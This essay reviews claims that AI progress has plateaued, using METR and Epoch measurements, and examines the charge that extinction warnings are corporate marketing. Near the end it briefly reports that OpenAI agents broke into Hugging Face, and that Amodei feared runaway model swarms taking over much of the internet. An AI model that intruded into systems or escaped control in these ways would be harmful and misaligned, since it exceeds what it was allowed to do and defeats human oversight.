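- "The critics are partly right": a particular method or product has disappointed, though the critics conclude too much from it.

We can check whether the trend continued, because two organisations have estimated the abilities of leading models going back to at least 2023.

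### Two yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks several times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which P is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person half an hour and a 20% chance on one that takes eight hours. The horizon describes task difficulty in terms of the time a person needs, and the model itself may finish in a few minutes.

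| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the others from METR's later estimates. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the figures for late 2025 may be a little too high compared with those below them. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In later estimates, the recent doubling time was about four months.

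These numbers are less precise than they look. METR first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and a revised set of tasks raised that by more than half. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR also has too few very long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the method is now of little use for measuring the best models.

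The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by the research institute Epoch AI, covers more kinds of work. It combines dozens of tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much as exam boards do to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

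On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so nobody can say how many points separate today's models from a dangerous one. Unlike much real work, the tests also have clear right answers, and companies have a strong incentive to train their models to do well on them. But an index like this should at least show if AI stops getting better at nearly everything.

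### Summer 2024: doubts about the money

In June 2024 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI* (2024), which asked whether spending on AI would ever pay off. The report put planned investment over the coming years at more than $1 trillion, with little to show for the spending so far. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, argued that the technology wasn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify the cost.

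Technology shares then lost about $800 billion in value on one Monday that August. Platformer's *Three reasons we’re in an AI bubble (and four reasons we’re not)* described investors wondering when they would get their money back, at a time when innovation also seemed to be slowing.

Recent results gave the doubters some support. GPT-4's rivals had mostly caught up with it without going far beyond it. On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, was only about four points ahead. Anyone who extrapolated from that trend would have expected very slow progress.

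Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox who had covered the dangers of AI since long before ChatGPT, replied in August with *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction*. She acknowledged a sober case for a bust. The next very expensive models might not solve problems valuable enough to pay for their training. Excitement would then fade, many start-ups would close, and investors would lose a lot of money.

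Piper's main reply was that the case for AI safety didn't depend on any of this. There is no reason to think machines can't reason as well as people, and much faster. Anyone who built such a machine could make a fortune, so companies will keep trying. Nobody knows how to supervise such a system once it acts independently. Piper thought that if a company promised to build one and failed, people should be glad of the extra time.

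She also noticed that sceptics and worriers disagreed less than they seemed to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, usually told her that superintelligence was possible but would need a new method. Ajeya Cotra, who studies when transformative AI might arrive, thought that language models might power such a system as an engine powers a car, with many other parts around it. The practical difference between these two views can be hard to find.

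But Piper expected the public to miss this. Many people thought "AI safety" meant the claim that superintelligence was only a few years away, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. If superintelligence didn't arrive by then, she expected to hear that "it turns out we didn't need AI safety".

The argument about profits was still going on in June 2026, when Covello was asking the same question he had asked in 2024 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *At some point you've got to make money*). The impression that AI itself was slowing lasted only a few months. Between June and December 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose about 12 points, roughly three times the gain of the previous 15 months.

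### November 2024: larger models, smaller gains

The next plateau claim had better technical evidence. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been a leading advocate of larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

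Some diminishing returns were part of the theory from the start. In a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model's error at predicting text is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used to train it. Ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. For years, these small reductions had brought surprisingly large improvements in what models could do. The new reports suggested that the improvements were no longer as large, or at least not large enough to justify the price.

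For *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Piper asked researchers in universities and companies about the reported slowdown. Most of their answers were versions of "slower is still fast". On this view, existing models could do much valuable work that nobody had yet turned into products, so AI's effects would grow for years even if the models didn't get much larger. Piper also joked that many sceptics had "predicted 20 of the last two AI slowdowns".

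Platformer was also impatient with the sceptics. Its article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* listed things that AI had done in 2024. It also argued that the technology industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year was a sign that the industry had already seen something real. The article admitted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong, as they did with clean technology in the 2000s. Advocates who had used the investment argument would regret it after a bust.

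OpenAI gave the strongest reply by releasing a different kind of model. Its o-series models learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trains them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. This training is why they do better with more computing power per question, even if the model is no larger. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each require working out a new rule. GPT-4o, a leading ordinary model from earlier that year, had scored 5%.

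The critics were right about Orion, which was a modest improvement for such an expensive model when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But they were wrong to treat problems with one method as a limit on AI. Piper had been careful to distinguish the two. She wrote that OpenAI's newest models were better than ever, but that nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from scale, so The Information's report might still be true.

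### June 2025: Apple's puzzles

Six months later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) whether the new models were reasoning at all. They gave the models puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

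The reasoning models beat ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on harder ones both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure in advance didn't help much. Marcus called the results a potential knockout blow for language models.

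Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wrote the most widely shared rebuttal. He listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, and later explained that he had written the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But two of its criticisms were serious:

- Some of the answers were too long. A tower with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at five tokens a move, the answer would take more than 160,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000.
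- Some of the puzzles were impossible. In one that involved crossing a river, no solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers in a boat that holds three. Apple still counted the models as having failed.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would solve a large tower, and they did. A programmer would naturally approach a puzzle with thousands of moves this way.

However, his objections don't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 80% of towers with seven disks but almost none with eight. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the length limit can't be the reason. A constant rate of careless mistakes doesn't explain it either. A model that completes 127 moves correctly 80% of the time should complete 255 moves correctly about

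0.8^(255/127) ≈ 64%

of the time. Something made the model much less reliable on the longer puzzle.

Sinha and colleagues offered a possible reason later that year in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They found that models make more mistakes when the text they are given contains their own earlier mistakes, although this affects reasoning models much less. In their tests, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simple task in one go.

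Their work also helps explain why time horizons can grow so quickly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If it gets 99.9% right, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which might look like a plateau on a test of single steps, lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

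The safety community's best answer to Apple's paper was that the critics were partly right. The models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but the paper tested what they could do at the time and gave little reason to think the weakness would last.

### August 2025: GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. The system for choosing which model answers each question broke, usage limits annoyed paying customers, and many people found the new model cold. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that Altman blamed the company's handling of the release and predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

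Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the full post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were starting to specialise. He added that people still had to tell AI what to aim for and check what it produced.

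Sacks went on to qualify his opening line. He praised the strong improvement in the models, said that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and allowed that a few companies might come to dominate once the investment boom ended. The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5 and thought only that it counted against the more extreme utopian and destructive scenarios.

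Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, made the stronger claim, writing on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The following month, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he described that race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications. That approach is sensible if AI remains an ordinary, though important, product.

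Sacks's evidence was weaker than he thought. The scenario he attacked begins when an AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Nobody claimed that such a system existed in August 2025, so both Sacks and most of the people he criticised would have expected several companies to be close together. That closeness is slight evidence against the view that the leading company would gradually pull away even before AI could speed up its own improvement, but it is almost no evidence about whether a takeoff will happen later.

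Competition is also less reassuring than he suggested. It makes it harder for one company to control everything, but if any of five companies could build a system that people can't control, all five have to be careful.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that AI progress was still on trend. GPT-5 was not much larger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap, and its time horizon was in line with METR's trend. OpenAI had caused the confusion by giving a modest refinement the name people expected it to save for a major advance. The same issue mentioned that another OpenAI system had scored high enough for a gold medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for the world's best school pupils. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also thought GPT-5 was basically on trend, and called the trend itself "pretty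 nuts".

In the same issue, Transformer reported evidence that time horizons, the measure it had used, may exaggerate how much useful work a model can do. METR had found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used without changes, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic checks on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but it doesn't suggest that AI had stopped improving.

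Leicht conceded more to the critics. He thought OpenAI's decision to use the name GPT-5 for a better product rather than a more capable model showed an interest in making money from roughly the abilities it already had. He also warned people who work on AI policy against following product launches so closely. Companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and those models may carry some of the greatest risks.

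Marcus took GPT-5 as proof that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. In a New York Times essay that September, he argued that governments needed to rethink policies built on inflated expectations. But even he, a leading sceptic, expected machines as capable as human experts by 2040. He estimated that AGI was around 8 to 15 years away and thought 2029 very unlikely. A government that believed him would still have good reason to prepare, though it could take longer to do so.

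Later measurements support Transformer's position. Within six months of GPT-5's release, the longest time horizon had more than tripled. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, roughly as much as in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Krishnan might reply that "imminent" meant within a few months, but he had called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, and a few months is far too short a window to use when deciding whether governments should prepare.

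### How Washington changed its mind

The officials' view later changed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, led the Trump administration to rethink AI risk. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed reports that the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before companies released them. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, said some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug" (the FDA is the American agency that approves medicines), and complained of infighting and a disorienting reversal.

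Trump settled on something milder, signing an order that set up a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models. Sacks, who had left his post by then, warned that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose its lead over China, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. He put that lead at only six to nine months and said every month counted. This argument depends on AI improving quickly, because a lead of a few months would hardly matter if the technology had stalled. In July Krishnan, who was also leaving, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

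So both men still opposed strict rules, but the debate around them was no longer about whether powerful AI was a fantasy. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a false story about a stall would permanently weaken the safety community's political influence. The White House accepted that story partly because of one disappointing product, then abandoned it within about nine months because of a more alarming one.

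This is only one case, though, and companies had plenty of money during those nine months. After a bust, the next alarming model might take much longer to arrive, and officials could keep believing that AI had stalled in the meantime. Policy also changed less than the mood did, since the administration ended up with a voluntary system.

### Late 2025: doubts from people who build AI

The next doubts came from researchers who were harder to dismiss as outsiders. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does, often failed at using a computer, and had been little help with an unusual programming project of his own.

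Sutskever appeared on the same podcast in November. He divided recent AI history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thought a new age of research was beginning. He said models did extremely well on tests but learned far less from each example than people do. He described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second one and then bring back the first when he complained. He thought a company could produce this mixture of strengths and weaknesses by choosing training problems that resembled the tests.

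Neither Karpathy nor Sutskever was claiming that AI had plateaued. Karpathy explained afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at parties in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is improving. He thought ten years should count as a very short timeline for AGI. Sutskever wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. He expected that in 5 to 20 years AI would be able to learn as well as a person.

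Replying that "slower is still fast" therefore hardly answered the doubters, who had said the same thing themselves. Karpathy's view conflicted with that of people who had told officials to expect AGI by 2027, but not with that of people who had told them to prepare for AGI within their careers.

Some people in the safety community conceded more. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the best models are improving "only slowly" outside programming, and describes progress as a series of bottlenecks that researchers overcome slowly and painfully. It treats whether AI is a bubble as a separate question.

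That concession now looks too generous. Epoch's index, which includes many tests outside programming, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no sign of levelling off. But the index combines all its tests into one number, so rapid progress in some subjects could mask slow progress in others. METR's tasks can't show whether this happened, because they are mostly about software.

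AI coding agents improved so quickly that Karpathy changed how he worked. In January 2026 he wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his programming by hand, with some help from autocomplete, and that by December he was leaving about 80% to agents. He still thought AGI was far away, since a tool can become much more useful in two months and still lack what he thinks a general intelligence needs.

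### 2026: a different disagreement

In February 2026 METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi, a blogger who writes a weekly newsletter about AI and worries that it will kill everyone, took the estimate in *AI #157* as a sign that progress was faster than he and others had expected. He also wrote about a fictional scenario, published by the research firm Citrini, in which AI agents become good enough to disrupt the whole economy by 2028. The scenario seemed to push share prices down because investors feared that AI would work too well, although most prices soon recovered.

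Some releases still disappointed people. In the same newsletter, Zvi called xAI's Grok 4.20 a disappointment and noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though an improvement, had attracted little attention. With several companies releasing models every few months, critics can nearly always point to a recent one that failed to impress.

Most of the remaining sceptics accepted that models were getting better at many things but denied that present methods would lead to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world behaves or plan well within it. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario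 has officially been postponed*, took a well-known forecast's move to later dates as a sign that such forecasts were unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic employees said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He flatly denied that Anthropic and OpenAI could build superintelligent AI, though he thought the attempt could do damage.

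These people could be right even if models keep gaining points on Epoch's index and completing longer tasks for METR, because the models might still lack some ability that neither organisation tests. LeCun could also be right that someone will have to invent a new method. But researchers have already got past one apparent limit by adding a new method to an old one, when they taught language models to reason at length. So progress could be fast even if present methods aren't enough, because nobody expects companies to use only those.

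A system also doesn't have to match a human in every respect to be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so despite whatever limitations LeCun and Newport believe they have. Someone can therefore be right about the limits of language models and still have a reason to want companies to keep control of the models. The attack was nowhere near a threat to humanity, and it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

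### Which replies aged well

The most accurate reply was "the trend continues." People who gave it in late 2024 and August 2025 expected AI to keep improving quickly, and it did. A disappointing launch would be weak evidence for the next plateau claim, because launches have disappointed people several times during a period of rapid progress.

But this reply would be the hardest to defend after a bust. All the measurements that support it come from years of rising spending on chips and data centres. If that spending collapsed, there would be much less reason to expect the trend to continue. METR's tasks are also already too easy to measure the best models properly, so advocates might have to defend the trend without one of their best measures of it.

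The "slower is still fast" argument hasn't been properly tested, because AI didn't slow down. Piper was too confident when she wrote in December 2024 that an AI-driven transformation was "definitely going to happen" even if nobody ever trained a larger model. The models she was writing about may have been capable enough to disrupt many jobs, but companies replaced those models before anyone could find out.

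Conceding specific points to the critics worked well. Larger models had in fact brought smaller gains, some models couldn't follow long procedures, and OpenAI had botched a launch. People who admitted these things lost nothing when AI improved. The broader concession that AI was improving only slowly outside programming held up less well.

Piper argued that the risk doesn't depend on the boom, because a powerful, uncontrolled AI would be dangerous even if current products were poor or the market crashed. The argument has needed no correction, but events couldn't easily have proved it wrong. It also gives officials no reason to act this year rather than in ten years. Mythos, a model they could see working, got their attention in 2026.

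## The charge that warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Those replies all assume that the people who warn about AI believe what they say. Many critics doubt this. They think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it's good for business, and that the safety community has helped with the marketing, knowingly or not. On this view, a bust would discredit the warnings by showing that the technology was never as powerful as the companies claimed.

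Critics have said this for years, but they found their largest audience in September 2026, after a young researcher left Anthropic.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. According to IBTimes Australia, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were locked in a race to get there first. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives soften their fears for the press.

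Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to prevent it. His post had 40 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected it with similar posts from other staff. One of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models was low, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the 10% estimate was his own, not Anthropic's.

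People outside the companies also warned of catastrophe. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster" and that models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He wanted independent evaluators to have deeper access to the leading companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to reach international agreements. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of runaway models could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Kommersant's *Politico* reported in Russian. Sam Altman,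 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment".

The replies came from several directions:

- Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic gain if investors think their technology is extraordinarily powerful and if competitors can't catch up, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*.
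- Philip Ball, a science writer, complained in Prospect that journalists treat the people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are dangerous because they are so brilliant.
- Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. He thinks governments should regulate AI's uses in medicine, commerce or defence separately instead of treating it as one technology.
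- Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who later became one of its critics, wrote in The Nerve in October that the existential risks were hype and the bubble was real.

These critics don't agree with each other. Lind's argument would work just as well if every warning were sincere. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) approvingly reported an interview in which Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, went further and called the fear of extinction a "doomsday cult". But members of a cult believe its teachings, so if Sankar is right, the warnings aren't a cynical sales pitch.

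### Four versions of the charge

The marketing charge comes in at least four versions, and each predicts different behaviour:

- Danger talk is advertising. If AI could kill everyone, it must be powerful enough to be worth investing in. Companies should then encourage their staff to talk about extinction, especially when they are raising money.
- It distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. People who hear about extinction should then care less about those harms.
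- It helps companies get rules that shut out competitors. They should then ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.
- It excuses a slowdown that the companies need for financial reasons. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the suspicion that calls for a slower pace come from a wish to cut the enormous cost of a race nobody can win. The companies that spend most should then be the keenest to slow down.

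### Evidence that the fears are sincere

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, answered the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

His main evidence about outside experts is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. He says that it covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, that over half of them put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

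These figures match the account of the survey in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. "Over half" was 51% of the 1,489 people who answered a version of that question. The median answer was 10% and the average about 18%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Such a bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. Even if only a quarter of those who didn't reply would have given a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%.

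Portfolio doesn't give the proportion of academics, though it reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. This supports Alexander, since a sales pitch by a few companies can't easily explain what hundreds of researchers elsewhere believe. But he gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey doesn't establish that outsiders are just as worried. It also dates from December 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues got similar results in an earlier round, which they ran in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

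Alexander's other outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is an imperfect example because he worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely. But he and Bengio now have no AI company to promote, whereas Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs one worth $3 billion.

The evidence about Amodei is stronger. In October 2013 he debated at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he worried about organisations racing to build AI and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise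 more money.

So Amodei's 2026 proposal closely resembles one he supported nine years earlier, when he had no shares in Anthropic to sell. The wider fear is old too, as even a critic confirms. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) remembers hearing the same warnings, and not believing them, in San Francisco, London and Oxford about a decade ago, when AI barely existed as a product.

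None of this shows that the warnings are correct, since people can be sincerely wrong for decades. A company may also have commercial reasons for when and how prominently it repeats them.

### Is it good advertising?

Warnings of danger can attract investors. Talking Points Memo's *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy?* describes the industry's alarming talk as an investment strategy. Venture capitalists make most of their money from a few companies that upend industries, so founders compete to sound disruptive. The article also says that years of this talk have badly damaged AI's reputation.

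The events of September fit the advertising theory poorly. If companies wanted their staff to frighten the public, Coxon wouldn't have needed to resign before speaking. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi makes this argument about interviews on extinction that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with AI company staff. He says such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing extinction, mainly through cultural pressure. Zvi shares the fear and wants people to take it seriously, but his explanation is consistent with Coxon's claim that executives soften their public statements.

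Some of those who spoke out also gave up money to do so. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Leicht points out in *The Flood* that current staff had a different reason for caution, because a public share sale was about to make many of them very rich.

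However, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that individuals who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. It calls the warnings good marketing for whistleblowers but a massive failure as marketing for the companies, because they could lead politicians to pause data centres and could spoil the companies' share offerings. In a poll for Politico a few days after Coxon's resignation, 63% of Americans saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity and 48% wanted to pause advanced AI, while 31% wanted it to continue.

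This defence is weak because voters and investors are different audiences. A warning can frighten a senator and still convince a fund manager that he mustn't miss out. Anthropic's share offering raised an enormous sum even after the uproar, which suggests that the warnings didn't hurt the sale much. The amount raised doesn't show that they helped, because Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue.

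### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

The easiest charge to test is that these warnings are a distraction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the critics' view that preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Ball agrees, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that if governments build rules around a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

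In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested this. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, and asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

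AI researchers show a similar pattern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while fewer than half were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster and still worry about deepfakes most of the time.

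So the charge seems wrong about what people care about, but it could still be right about how institutions divide their attention. Newspapers have limited space and Congress has limited time, and an experiment in which people read a few headlines can't show how either institution would divide them. Ball's complaint is partly about institutional attention. He and the linguist Emily Bender object that reporters interview AI companies' staff respectfully but treat critics as token sceptics or ignore them.

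But the September alarm also drew attention to ordinary misconduct. Gary Marcus, who thinks constant talk of extinction has made matters worse, welcomed two developments that followed, both concerning things that had already happened. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent Altman a letter demanding answers about OpenAI's security lapses, and the legal group Protect Democracy filed a lawsuit, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026).

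### Would the rules shut out competitors?

The companies have reason to worry about competition. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, usually for much less than a closed model costs, and many of these models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites this estimate and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models that July. OpenAI also reportedly supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. The theory predicts requests like these.

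The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes the accusation more broadly. It claims that people who warn about AI want a small class of approved gatekeepers and see independent developers as the enemy, though it also says most of those giving the warnings are sincere.

Amodei's proposals fit the theory less well. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic would burden Anthropic, and a slowdown among the leaders alone would help their competitors. If the leaders were four months ahead and halved their pace while everyone else continued at full speed, the competitors would catch up in eight months. Slowing down protects the leaders only if the rules also hold back the companies behind them. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that large companies shouldn't be allowed to coordinate in ways that keep cheaper rivals out.

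The theory also does not easily explain why AI leaders disagree about regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light rules. If OpenAI's leaders saw strict regulation as a reliable way to crush competitors, he would have had little reason to oppose it.

### Do the companies need a rest?

A truce could save AI companies a lot of money, because none can easily stop buying chips while the others continue. Burry adds that a slowdown and a delayed share offering would give the companies more time while making the technology sound even more powerful.

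But if money were the main reason for supporting the slowdown, Zuckerberg should have supported it too, because Meta was spending as heavily as almost anyone and running short of cash. He opposed it. Huang also opposed it, but that is weaker evidence because he sells the chips. Anthropic had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing capacity, which would be strange if it wanted an excuse to spend less. And Amodei was asking for coordination in 2017, long before anyone was spending that much on data centres.

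Altman's motives are harder to judge. A company that badly needed money would usually want to sell shares while prices were high, so his delay counts slightly against the theory. But a chief executive who expected little interest from investors would also find it less embarrassing to cite safety as the reason for waiting.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He also thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation, since any of them could simply stop. If he is right, Amodei may fear AI and still be unwilling to make all the sacrifices that acting on that fear would require.

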